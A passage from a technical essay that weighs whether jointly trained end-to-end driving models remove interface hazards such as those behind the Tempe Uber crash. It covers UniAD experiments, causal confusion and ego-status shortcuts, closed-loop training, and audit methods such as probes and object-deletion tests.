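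Connected modules beat both unconnected modules and a design with no modules. This favours the modular end-to-end design over a monolithic one, but it doesn't test the removal claim, because none of the versions used separately trained modules with hand-defined messages. The metric was also weak. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) found that a small network using only the car's own motion data, with no view of the road, matched the best models on that metric. In later closed-loop tests, where the model's actions change its next inputs, UniAD completed only about one route in six.

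In one of UniAD's illustrations, the tracking module missed two vehicles near an intersection, one of them approaching fast. The planner also receives the bird's-eye-view features directly, and it still gave heavy weight to the parts of that input showing the two vehicles. If it had received only a list of tracked objects, it would have had no information about them. This shows how learned features can carry information that an object list omits, although it is a single example and heavy weighting does not prove that the vehicles changed the plan.

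A March 2026 study by Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, gives reason to doubt that giving the planner more information is better. It examines the interface between perception and planning in a six-camera model. Perception produces a grid of 100 by 100 cells covering the ground around the car, with a list of numbers in each cell. Before the planner, the researchers inserted a compression step that hides the outermost fifth of the grid on each side and merges the remaining cells into square patches. They ran each version of the model in closed loop on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes in a driving simulator.

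| Cells or patches passed to the planner | Routes completed successfully (%) | Open-loop trajectory error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no compression) | 36.4 | 1.45 |
| 6,000 (sides hidden) | 42.0 | 1.53 |
| 1,500 | 48.2 | 1.43 |
| 375 | 57.4 | 1.43 |
| 240 | 40.9 | 1.73 |

Success rose by more than half as the message shrank to 375 patches, then collapsed when it shrank a little further. The open-loop error barely changed over most of that range, so a developer who relied on recordings would have missed the improvement. Even a hand-written rule that hid the sides of the grid from the planner only at test time raised success to 41.4 per cent.

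Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner given the full grid learned shortcuts, cues that predict the right output in the training data without being the reason for it. Its attention went to scattered and often irrelevant cells far from the car. If they are right, the full message contained everything the planner needed, but the planner used the wrong parts. Elluswamy recognises the danger. He estimates that Tesla's network has to reduce about two billion inputs to two outputs, the next steering and acceleration values, and he does not want it to brake because tree branches are shaking.

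A defender of joint training could fairly reply that Holtz and colleagues froze the perception network in these runs, so training on the driving error could adjust the compression and the planner but not the grid itself. Perhaps a fully trained model would learn to discard the clutter. The effect was also much smaller on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real drives, where removing the patches lowered the score of 86.6 by 1.0 point. The researchers warn that their compression may not suit motorways, where a car needs to see further. The study does establish that designers still choose the width of the message, and that this choice can determine whether the car completes its route.

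Other papers from 2026 disagree about which approach to take. *MOJITO* (2026) criticises most end-to-end models for keeping a bottleneck between perception and planning, where the planner receives only a compressed summary and cannot query the sensor data. *UniTeD* (2026) reports a gain of 2.8 points on a driving score from unifying perception and planning instead of keeping them separate, and attributes the gain to relieving that bottleneck. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) located a bottleneck inside UniAD's planner, which compresses the whole scene into a single list of numbers. With the training objective unchanged, a planner that used a separate list for each criterion raised the closed-loop score from 40.5 to 59.4. UniAD's bottleneck came from the architecture its designers chose, and training had to work within that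 architecture.

### Old planners on a learned model's output

In November 2026, *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested the use of the message more directly by freezing UniAD and replacing only its final plan. Look built 16 conventional planners by combining four ways of choosing a path with four ways of choosing the speed and exact line along it. The planners used only readable output from UniAD's modules: tracked objects with forecasts, predicted occupancy and a mask of the drivable road. The tests covered 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real drives as photorealistic scenes and inserts extra cars.

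Nine of the 16 conventional planners scored above UniAD's own planner and seven scored below. The best raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the best conventional planner completed the route with the same perception. In those 31 runs, the hand-defined message contained enough information to avoid the crash, but UniAD's planner crashed even though it had been trained on richer learned features.

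Caution does not explain why the conventional planner collided less often. It started more slowly, but its advantage was largest where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed. With stationary cars in the way, it had 13 collisions in 80 scenarios, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner.

The planner's failures, however, support the point about lost information, because the planner depended on incomplete inputs. It gained nothing against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD did not forecast the turn. It also left the route more often in bends, because the predicted road mask often lacked the branch it needed.

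UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, ahead of every conventional planner. Look did not repeat the experiment with a stronger end-to-end model. Joint training also partly shaped UniAD's perception, so the results don't show that a traditional modular stack would have done as well. They do count against inferring that the planner uses what the message contains because the driving error shaped the message. Training UniAD to imitate human trajectories and avoid overlap with other cars in recorded scenes was evidently not enough to make it drive around a stationary car in a new scene.

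### How much data separate modules need

Some defenders of modules accept that joint training may produce better messages but object that it needs far too much data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made the best-known version of this argument in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Both worked at Mobileye, a driver-assistance supplier that Shashua co-founded and that had a commercial stake in modular designs. That stake doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

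If a system fails once in N situations, a tester has to observe about N situations to see a single failure. Confirming that an end-to-end system fails rarely enough therefore requires an enormous test set, and training it probably requires even more data.

Separate modules offer a way round this if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. A car hits another vehicle, say, only if the camera detector misses it, the radar detector misses it too, and it is in a dangerous position. If the events are nearly independent, their probabilities multiply:

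P(accident) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

Here T is the number of events, and c measures how far they depart from independence; c is 1 when earlier events do not make a later one more likely. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example, three events each have a probability of one in a million and c is 1.1, which gives about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, about 16 million examples without a failure would establish the three individual rates with 95 per cent confidence, while testing the whole system directly to the same standard would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ examples.

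The result depends on c. Suppose that one camera miss in ten coincides with a radar miss, perhaps because an oddly shaped trailer confuses both. The chance that both miss is then one in ten million rather than one in a trillion, which makes c 100,000. To measure c, testers have to observe joint failures, which are rare, so they again need a huge test set.

The argument also has a gap exactly where interface hazards occur. To get from modules to the whole car, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the bound

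P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of the modules' failure probabilities) + P(system fails | every module works)

They describe the last term as covering events beyond the designers' control, such as a tyre exploding, and assume that it is close to zero. But an interface hazard can also make the system fail while every module works. If "module" means perception or prediction, the Tempe crash belongs in the term they assume is close to zero. Their own modules are broader, such as "whatever prevents hitting pedestrians", which would make Tempe a module failure. But that failure did not require several rare and independent faults to coincide, so the multiplication no longer applies. In either case, only tests of the complete stack can show that the neglected risk is small, and those tests need as many examples as tests of an end-to-end model.

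Learning theory offers a further reply about training, though in a different setting. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied programs that produce an answer through a chain of steps. When training reveals only the final answer, the number of examples needed can stay constant as the chain gets longer, grow in proportion to its length, or grow at almost any rate in between. When training also reveals the intermediate steps, the number no longer depends on the chain's length. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) includes a theorem about tasks in which a single step is arbitrarily hard to learn, but the final answer takes no examples to learn because it is the same whatever that step produces.

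A driving stack is not a chain of identical steps, so these results can't be used to calculate how many recordings it needs. They do mean that splitting a task into parts has no general advantage in training. They also suggest that labels for intermediate tasks, which UniAD uses, can help a jointly trained model. The 2016 argument about testing still holds, because a developer who can check only the final trajectory must test a vast number of situations to confirm a very low failure rate.

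### Hand-written rules that survive training

The premise about rules is literally true, since a removed rule cannot misfire. How far it supports the argument depends on how many rules joint training actually removes.

UniAD still has several hand-set interface rules. When it drives, it accepts a new object only if the object's classification score reaches 0.4, and it deletes a track once the score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds. Hu and colleagues set these numbers by hand. During training they used a different filter, based on how well a predicted box overlaps the true one, so the driving error never affects the deletion rule. Unlike Uber's track reset, UniAD's rule tolerates short gaps, but it poses the same kind of hazard because an unusual object with a persistently low score loses its history.

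UniAD also includes a hand-written optimiser, which runs only after training and shifts the network's proposed trajectory away from areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied. In the nuScenes test, it cut the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent, but increased the plan's distance from the human driver's path at one second from 0.44 to 0.54 metres. The optimiser adds a hand-defined interface, in which the final path depends on an occupancy forecast that may be wrong.

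A monolithic model has fewer places for such rules. It still needs something to turn its output into brake pressure, and its developers may limit or filter that output.

### The Tempe rules one by one

A network that takes in both radar and lidar and keeps its own memory would have no rule that drops the radar's speed estimate once the lidar detects the object. It would have to learn from recordings how to combine data from the two sensors.

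Joint training would almost certainly remove the track reset. A monolithic model has no label whose change could trigger a reset. A modular end-to-end model like UniAD carries a learned description of each object from one moment to the next, and a change of class does not by itself erase that description. A hand-set rule may still decide when a track ends, however.

Joint training would remove the coded rules that assign a goal to each class of object, such as the rules that a bicycle in a traffic lane follows that lane and that "other" objects are stationary. However, a network can still learn the bicycle rule from the recordings, because most bicycles in them follow their lanes.

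The system had no goal for crossing mid-block, so joint training would have to fill a gap rather than delete a rule. It would do so only if the recordings contained enough people crossing away from crosswalks, and enough of them pushing bicycles.

**Action suppression.** The one-second delay is a filter on braking. If it were applied to a trained model's output, training would not propagate the driving error back through it, so the delay would stay unchanged. Better perception might reduce false alarms and so weaken the case for the delay, but an engineer would still have to remove it.

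The caps on deceleration and jerk, and the rule against braking hard just to soften an impact, would also stay until someone changed them.

In Tempe the deletions might well have been enough to prevent the collision. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped by braking steadily at about 2.7 m/s². With a correct forecast at that point, there would have been no emergency for the emergency rules to apply to.

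A pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. Full braking on the Tempe road could stop the car just short of the pedestrian, in about 28 metres including a brake delay of 0.3 seconds. A jointly trained planner might call for that braking immediately, but if action suppression were still in place, the car would be 10 metres from the pedestrian before the brakes were allowed to respond.

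## The argument that unsafe interactions persist inside the network

Critics of the removal claim start from the premise that deleting a rule does not remove the unsafe interaction it caused. A network can relearn Uber's bicycle rule from recordings, and it can also learn rules that no engineer would write. The best-documented example is that a car should keep doing whatever it is already doing.

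### Braking because the brake light is on

Causal confusion means mistaking something that accompanies the right action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two identical networks that learn to drive by copying a human. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked.

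1. In the recordings the driver sees a pedestrian and brakes, and the light stays on for as long as the braking lasts.
2. After the first moment, every image of braking therefore shows the light, which always looks the same. Pedestrians vary in size, clothing and position, so they are a harder cue to learn.
3. Network A reduces its training error by braking when the light is on. It also does well on recordings kept back for testing, because a human is working the brake in those too.
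4. On the road, network A works the brake itself. The light stays off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake until the light comes on.

Network B has only the pedestrian to go by, and it drives well.

The dashboard light is just an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduce the results of an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. Past positions show what the driver was just doing, which is an excellent guide to what the driver will do in the next fraction of a second. When the networks drove, however, the one with past positions had about 6.5 collisions and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 collisions and 1.3 interventions for the one without. The collision figures varied very widely, so the direction of the difference is more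 informative than its size.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar problem in a network they tested in the CARLA driving simulator. A car waiting at a red light is nearly always still waiting a moment later, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. On some test drives it stopped and never set off again. They trained versions on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of drives that failed this way rose with the amount of data.

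To fix this, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, which made it less dependent on the speed input. In an unfamiliar town and new weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets but only from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, and some cars still got stuck. They note that a system with an explicit traffic-light detector avoids this problem in theory, although the systems of that kind they tested did worse overall.

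Causal confusion is one way a network can learn a shortcut. Look lists three shortcuts that other researchers have found in learned planners: copying the driver's previous action, relying on the car's own motion, and depending on the target point supplied by the navigation system.

### Planning from the speedometer

Ego status is the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn, often together with a navigation command such as "turn left". A planner needs it because every trajectory starts from the car's current speed. But if the recorded driver has already begun to brake for a pedestrian, ego status includes the deceleration. Like the dashboard light, this can let a planner continue the braking without using the image.

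*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much planning depends on camera images and speed input in VAD, a modular end-to-end model similar to UniAD. In the nuScenes open-loop test, VAD's planned positions were on average 0.37 metres from the human driver's. When Li and colleagues blanked out every camera image, the model's detection score dropped to zero, but its planning error rose only to 0.46 metres. When they restored the images and halved the speed input, the error rose to 3.19 metres. Almost three quarters of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where keeping the same speed and direction is usually right.

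The false speeds are weaker evidence than they seem, because any competent planner given the wrong speed will plan from it, so much of that error is unavoidable. The blank images are better evidence, because a planner that depended on the scene should plan badly without it. But without images, VAD's collision rate rose from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent and its plans hit the kerb about one and a half times as often, so the cameras were contributing something. A low open-loop error does not show how much, so *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) tries to measure a planner's reliance on the scene directly.

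Newer benchmarks have had mixed success in closing this loophole. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the live camera input of a strong planner, DrivoR, with stored image features from earlier drives past the same place. These features carry information about the road but not about the current traffic. On NAVSIM, which evaluates a single four-second plan from a recorded starting point, this version scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras. It even stopped at some red lights, though in most of those cases the recorded car was already braking and the planner simply continued braking.

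Planning without cameras worked much less well in closed loop. Every Bench2Drive route starts with the car standing still, so the initial ego status provides no useful information, and the version without cameras completed 9.5 per cent of routes, against 30.5 per cent for the version with them. These results make a high NAVSIM score poor evidence that a planner reacts to pedestrians, though they don't show that DrivoR ignores its cameras when it has them.

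### Two repairs from 2025

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, attribute the problem to the architecture. In VAD, ego status enters the network that builds the bird's-eye view of the scene, so the planner receives speed information mixed with everything else. Their model, AdaptiveAD, has two branches. One builds the view without ego status and plans from the scene, while the other plans mainly from the car's own motion. A further network combines the two. Tang and colleagues then gave both VAD and AdaptiveAD false speeds.

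| Speed input | VAD, NAVSIM score | AdaptiveAD, NAVSIM score | VAD, Bench2Drive success (%) | AdaptiveAD, Bench2Drive success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 81.2 | 86.4 | 16.9 | 19.2 |
| Half | 78.5 | 84.6 | 13.2 | 16.4 |
| One and a half times | 67.9 | 76.6 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Zero | 51.5 | 61.4 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

AdaptiveAD does better than VAD in every row, but it still loses many of its successful routes when the speed input is wrong. At one and a half times the true speed, it loses 50 per cent and VAD loses 57 per cent. At an input of zero, the losses are 70 and 80 per cent. On nuScenes, a speed input of zero multiplied the trajectory error of both models by about nine. The repair therefore made the model somewhat more robust but left most of the sensitivity in place. Some of that sensitivity is legitimate, but the model still has the motion branch, and the combining network can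 still give it more weight.

In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to the human trajectories that the planner learns to copy, which reflect the driver's style and small steering errors as well as the road. Their method, PGS, therefore takes much of the training signal from the model's own perception. It moves the recorded path onto the centre of the detected lane and trains the planner to choose between the current lane and its neighbours. It also penalises the planner when its planned path overlaps the forecast position of another road user.

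On Bench2Drive this model completed 48.6 per cent of routes and passed 55 per cent of the emergency-braking scenarios, while VAD completed 15.0 per cent and passed 18.6 per cent. When Huang and colleagues trained their baseline network by pure imitation, it succeeded in 14.9 per cent of merging and overtaking scenarios, compared with 54.2 per cent for the full method, although the two had similar open-loop errors of 0.87 and 0.77 metres. A version that was never trained directly to match the human trajectory had an open-loop error of 2.89 metres but still succeeded in 33.4 per cent of these scenarios.

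This is a much larger gain than AdaptiveAD's, though the model still failed almost half of the emergency-braking scenarios. The method also reintroduces hand-written rules, this time in training. The overlap penalty depends on the forecast, so if the model forecasts that a woman with a bicycle will travel along the next lane, her forecast positions never overlap the car's path, and the penalty stays at zero while the car drives towards her. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate perception. Without the two lane-based signals, the penalty raised success in merging from 16.5 to 25.0 per cent but halved it in overtaking, from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent, probably because the planner became too cautious around stationary obstacles.

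### A learned model on the Tempe road

Suppose a jointly trained model has to handle the Tempe scene. It has no track reset or table of goals, and it keeps two seconds of history, as VAD does. Its developers trained it on ordinary driving, in which almost nobody crosses mid-block. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose the recordings contain one object that looks like a person with a bicycle crossing a traffic lane for every 1,000 such objects travelling along it. A network that has learned this ratio starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that such an object is crossing. Suppose also that each half-second of observed sideways movement is 100 times as likely if the object is crossing as if it is drifting within its lane. By Bayes' rule, each half-second of this movement then multiplies the odds by 100. The last column shows the same calculation for a network trained on one crossing for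 every ten objects that keep to the lane.

| Sideways movement observed | Probability of crossing, few crossings in training (%) | Probability of crossing, many crossings in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 seconds | 9 | 91 |
| 1.0 second | 91 | 99.9 |

Uber's software had a written assumption that a bicycle follows its lane, and the learned model makes the same assumption at odds of 1,000 to 1. With these odds, the model needs an extra half-second to reach the same probability that a bicycle is leaving its lane, and at 20 metres per second the car covers 10 metres in that time. The learned assumption is still milder than the written one, because enough evidence overturns it. In Tempe, the lidar had measured the woman's position for about three seconds by the last moment to brake, so a car whose model weighed the evidence this way would have had time to stop.

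However, ordinary training may not produce a model that weighs the evidence this way. Suppose human drivers brake at 3 m/s² for a person crossing, one recorded scene in 100,000 contains such a crossing, and the model's predictions differ from the drivers' behavior by about 0.3 m/s² in all other scenes. These everyday differences contribute 0.3² = 0.09 to the average squared error. Ignoring every crossing adds 3² ÷ 100,000 = 0.00009, a thousand times less. Learning to brake for crossings would therefore barely reduce the average error, and a developer who watches that average would not notice the failure. On a clear road at night, holding the current speed matches the human driver in nearly every recording. A model that had learned this shortcut could keep driving at 44 mph even though its memory still held the woman's sideways movement.

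Reluctance to brake can return too. Suppose that further training penalises the model by C for a collision and by B for hard braking that turns out to be needless. If p is the probability that the woman is crossing, and braking would prevent the collision, then braking costs (1 − p) × B on average and driving on costs p × C. Braking is the cheaper choice when

p > B ÷ (B + C)

With C = 100 and B = 1, the threshold is about 1 per cent. If the model trained on few crossings updates its estimate every half-second, it brakes after the first half-second, when the probability is 9 per cent. If passengers then complain about sudden braking and the developer raises B to 25, the threshold rises to 20 per cent and the model brakes only after a full second.

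The added half-second resembles action suppression, although nobody wrote a delay into the code. It has the advantage of ending as soon as the evidence is strong enough, whereas Uber's timer always ran for its full second. An engineer could read that one second in Uber's source code, but the learned delay is harder to find because it depends on B, on C and on the number of crossings in the recordings.

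Some published training methods have features that could contribute to unsafe interactions inside the network. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with terms for collisions and comfort, and changing their weights makes the same policy drive cautiously or aggressively. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) rewards a planner for matching a recorded human's position and speed, so any braking that the human did not do lowers the planner's reward.

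Replayed traffic may add to the effect. In Canevaro and colleagues' simulator, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. If the planner brakes harder than the human did, a recorded car can hit it from behind, and the simulator ends the run with a penalty. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving system openpilot, reports a related artefact in which replayed cars ran into a car that had stopped on time but set off late. Neither paper shows that replay made a planner reluctant to brake, though Canevaro and colleagues list late braking among their planner's remaining failures.

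### What closed-loop training corrects

Supporters of joint training largely accept that imitation teaches bad habits, but argue that better training removes them. They propose more data, reinforcement learning in simulation, and other closed-loop training. *PerlAD* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, through trial and error with rewards, lets a model establish causal dependencies that imitation misses.

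The dashboard light example shows why this can work. When network A drives in a simulator, the light comes on only if the network brakes. If the network waits for the light, it hits the pedestrian and receives a penalty, so training weakens its reliance on the light. The car's speed also no longer reflects what a careful human did, so copying it stops being a good strategy.

Canevaro and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison. They trained the same small network on the same data both by imitation and in closed loop, then tested each version on nuPlan, a closed-loop planning benchmark, with traffic that reacted to it. The imitation-trained version scored 32.4 out of 100 and the closed-loop version 86.5. Ego status also helped their planner, whereas another group's imitation-trained planner lost nearly 10 points when given more of it. This is good evidence that closed-loop training can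 make ego status useful to a planner instead of a shortcut. However, their planner receives object lists and a map instead of camera images, so the experiment does not cover joint training of perception and planning.

Studies of models that do use cameras support the same conclusion. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, rebuilt risky moments from recorded drives as photorealistic simulations and trained their model in them. Its collision rate was a third of that of imitation-trained models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also reports fewer collisions after closed-loop training, again in simulation. In *Lao Siji*, closed-loop training cut from 21 to 3 the number of scenes in which the car left its route while turning. Longer imitation of recordings gave the lowest open-loop error among comparable versions but added the most at-fault failures.

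More data alone is a weaker remedy. Rowe and colleagues argue that more recordings do not remove the limits of imitation. Codevilla and colleagues' stuck cars fit that view, although 100 hours in one simulated town is a poor guide to what a large commercial fleet can collect. Which data developers add matters more than how much. In the Tempe example, a hundredfold increase in the share of crossings saves the half-second, but developers first have to realise that crossings are missing.

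Closed-loop training has the same limitation. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, other road users repeat their recorded movements, so a pedestrian crosses mid-block only if one did so in a recording. The modules that detect and forecast other road users also stay frozen during this training. A learned forecast that bicycles follow their lanes could therefore persist, even though the planner has a separate image encoder that is still being trained.

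Rowe and colleagues let copies of one driving policy control all the road users in a simplified simulator, instead of relying on recorded behaviour. This produces many encounters that are rare in recordings. Their planner averaged 38.5 in HUGSIM, compared with 35.7 for the same planner trained on human trajectories, but it scored lower in the hardest group of scenarios, 21.6 compared with 32.5. The copies all learn to drive, so a person pushing a bicycle across the road is unlikely to appear unless a developer adds one.

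The 2025 and 2026 results therefore support the claim that closed-loop training weakens common shortcuts, but they provide much less evidence about rare hazards. Almost all of them are average scores from simulators, and an average can improve greatly while the response to a one-in-100,000 scene stays wrong. Developers can probably train away a dangerous behavior once they have identified it and can simulate it, just as Uber's engineers could have removed the track reset once they had identified it.

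### Whether a shortcut is an interface hazard

Suppose a planner has learned the shortcut of holding its speed, and drives on even though perception has represented a pedestrian correctly. In a model with named modules, this is better described as a badly learned planner than as an interface hazard. The shortcut does pass the practical test for an interface hazard, because changing only how the planner uses perception's output would remove the danger. But a planner's job is to use information, so nearly any planning mistake would pass that test. The definition also requires each part to work as designed, and no designer would accept a planner that disregards pedestrians.

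It also resembles an unsafe specification. The network met its training objective of closely matching the recordings, but that objective omitted something that safety requires.

The classification changes if the shortcut depends on a connection that designers chose. If Tang and colleagues are right that VAD's problem comes from feeding ego status into the scene network, then an interface is at least partly the cause, and changing it should help. In their tests, changing it helped modestly. The definition does not apply to a monolithic model, because such a model has no designed parts whose exchange of information could be at fault.

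The critics are therefore right that the dangerous state from Tempe can persist in a jointly trained model. Their claim that this is the same interaction is weaker. The experiments mostly show faults in what a planner learned, and none reproduces the track reset, because nothing in recordings of human drivers would train a network to discard a pedestrian's tracking history whenever her label changes.

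UniAD's hand-written optimiser is a clearer interface hazard. Li and colleagues found that it lowered the collision rate but raised the rate at which plans hit the kerb from 1.7 to 7.8 per cent. The network proposed a path and the optimiser moved it away from obstacles, both as designed, but the optimiser did not take the road's edge into account. An engineer can find that omission by reading the optimiser's inputs and correct it by adding the edge. To correct a learned shortcut, developers have to change the training, retrain the model and test whether the shortcut has gone.

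## Whether an interaction inside a network can be observed, specified and traced

In their reply, the critics also assume that an unsafe interaction inside a network is hidden, so no hazard analysis can identify it. "Hidden" can mean that the interaction cannot be observed, cannot be specified or cannot be traced, and a network can allow one of these without allowing the other two.

An interaction is observable if someone with access to the running system can read what one part of the computation passes to another and tell whether the second part uses it. It is specified if a requirement states what the interaction should be, so that a reviewer could identify a wrong interaction before a crash. It is traceable if an investigator can show, after a failure, that the interaction caused the failure.

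Uber's track reset was observable in the log, and investigators traced much of the failed prediction to it. The reset was less well specified than it looks, because although the code defined exactly what happened to an object's history when its label changed, a reviewer had no known requirement for stable labels to check that rule against.

Interactions in a jointly trained model can have some of these properties without the others. Every such model has to stop at red lights, so that behaviour is specified even if nobody can say which internal numbers represent the light's colour. An engineer who deletes a parked van from a model's representation may observe that the planned speed rises by 3 per cent, but have no requirement for judging whether that is too much. De Haan and colleagues traced extra collisions to one input, the car's past positions, without examining the inside of the network.

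### Information the network holds and information the planner uses

Researchers often read a learned representation with a probe, a small separate model that they train to recover one chosen fact from a network's internal numbers without changing the network. If a probe can recover a pedestrian's sideways speed in scenes it was not trained on, that speed is decodable from the representation, but the planner may not use it.

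Take a toy planner that receives two numbers from perception: the car's current deceleration z₁ and the sideways speed z₂ of a woman beside the lane. It sets the braking b by

b = 1.0 × z₁ + 0.02 × z₂

The car is not braking yet, so z₁ = 0, and the woman is walking at 1.5 m/s, so z₂ = 1.5. A probe recovers her speed exactly. The planner brakes at only 0.03 m/s², but a car in the Tempe position 3.9 seconds before impact needed about 2.7 m/s². If an engineer overwrites z₂ with zero, the braking falls by only 0.03 m/s², which shows that the planner hardly uses her speed. With a weight of 1.0 on z₁, the planner takes the shortcut of continuing whatever the car is already doing.

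The same gap appeared in Look's simulations, where UniAD's planner hit cars in runs that a conventional planner completed using UniAD's own readable output.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is missing. Suppose that two internal numbers are each +1 or −1, and that the woman is crossing exactly when they match. A planner can tell whether she is crossing by multiplying them. A probe that takes a weighted sum and applies a single cutoff cannot get all four combinations right, so an analyst using it might report that the information is missing. A more powerful probe can get all four right, but with enough capacity it could also find the woman in the raw camera image, before any part of the driving model has processed it, so its success would not show that the model had detected her.

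Probes also find only what someone chose to look for, so they can miss a hazard that nobody anticipated. Sparse-feature methods rewrite the network's internal numbers as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active in any one scene. A person then labels each feature after looking at the scenes that activate it, so no one has to choose a fact in advance. This could reveal a dependence that no one would have probed for. But the label is a guess from examples, and a feature that is active whenever the car brakes may not contribute to the braking.

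Driving models that write out a reason for each manoeuvre need the same caution, because the reason may not influence the path. If training separately rewards sentences that resemble human explanations and paths that resemble human paths, a model can produce "slowing for the pedestrian" and a slowing path without either depending on the other. To test for this, an engineer has to change the sentence to "the road is clear" and see whether the path changes. If it does not, the sentence did not influence the choice of path, though it may still describe the path correctly.

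### An audit that removes road users one at a time

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) presents an audit method that applies this kind of intervention to finished planners. It first describes causal confusion in statistical terms, using S for the scene as perception represents it, Y for the plan and C for the context, such as the weather or the type of road. Context influences both what is in the scene and how people drive.

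Suppose that half the recordings come from residential streets and half from main roads. A mailbox is in view in 80 per cent of the residential scenes and 20 per cent of the main-road scenes. Drivers slow down in 50 per cent of the residential scenes and 10 per cent of the others, and take no notice of mailboxes. The recordings then give

P(slow | mailbox) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

P(slow | no mailbox) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18

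This is P(Y|S), how often drivers slow given what is in view, and a network that fits it without recognising the type of street will slow for mailboxes. P(Y|do(S)) is how often drivers would slow if someone set S by hand, for instance by putting up a mailbox in every scene whatever the street:

P(slow | do(mailbox)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

Taking every mailbox away also gives 0.30, so mailboxes have no effect on the drivers. The general formula averages over contexts c in their natural proportions:

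P(Y | do(S)) = Σ P(Y | S, c) × P(c)

Guo and colleagues do not calculate this sum for a real planner. They point out that if mailboxes accompanied slowing in every context in the recordings, comparing contexts could not expose the confusion. They therefore bring in a rule from outside the data, based on whether an object could physically matter to the car. On a real planner the audit runs as follows:

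1. Run the model on a scene and record its plan.
2. Delete one detected road user by setting its list of numbers to zero, rerun only the planning part, and measure how far the plan changes. This is the object's influence. Divide it by the largest influence in the scene.
3. Calculate a plausibility score ρ between 0 and 1 from the object's position, speed, class and detection confidence. Objects in the car's path, heading into it or close to a collision score high.
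4. Flag the object if its relative influence times (1 − ρ) is above 0.5. Never flag an object with ρ of 0.6 or more.

They first tried the method on 400 artificial scenes with a simple planner they had built to brake for mailboxes, so they knew which objects it wrongly relied on. Of the objects the audit flagged, 95 per cent were among these, and it found 89 per cent of them all. Flagging objects only by their influence on the plan was right just 34 per cent of the time, because real hazards also strongly influence the plan.

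They then audited SparseDrive, a public end-to-end model with 86 million weights, on 81 moments from nuScenes containing 4,016 detected road users. Deleting a physically relevant road user changed the plan by 4.6 per cent on average, and deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5 per cent, a ratio of about 9.5. Deleting the most influential irrelevant road user in each scene changed the plan by 4.8 per cent on average.

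Guo and colleagues conclude that SparseDrive mostly responds to the right objects but sometimes relies on an irrelevant object as heavily as on a relevant one. The ratio supports the first claim. For the second, they compare the largest of about 40 irrelevant influences in a scene with the average relevant one, but the largest of 40 small numbers will usually be well above their average even if they are noise. A fairer comparison would use the most influential relevant object in the same scene. Still, a change of about 5 per cent in response to something the car could not have hit is a real dependence, and finding it did not require understanding the format of the representation.

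The number of flagged objects, 1.63 per scene, should also be discounted. Guo and colleagues count only 64 relevant road users in one breakdown, so at least 17 of the 81 scenes had none. The most influential object in such a scene always has a relative influence of 1, so the audit flags it if ρ is below 0.5, however little it changes the plan.

When Guo and colleagues deleted all the flagged objects, the open-loop error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from zero to 0.08 per cent. They take the small change as evidence that open-loop error does not reflect what a planner relies on. They may be right, but some of the deleted objects may also have been useful to the planner, or the zeroed entries may have disrupted it because they are unlike anything in ordinary driving data.

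The audit has limits that matter for interface hazards. It removes road users but leaves ego status unchanged, so it cannot detect a planner that simply holds its speed. If two objects carry the same information, deleting only one may change nothing. Guo and colleagues say that a shortcut spread thinly over many objects needs a different test. The method also requires a model that keeps a separate list of numbers for each object. A monolithic model might not keep such lists, though an engineer can still edit its camera images.

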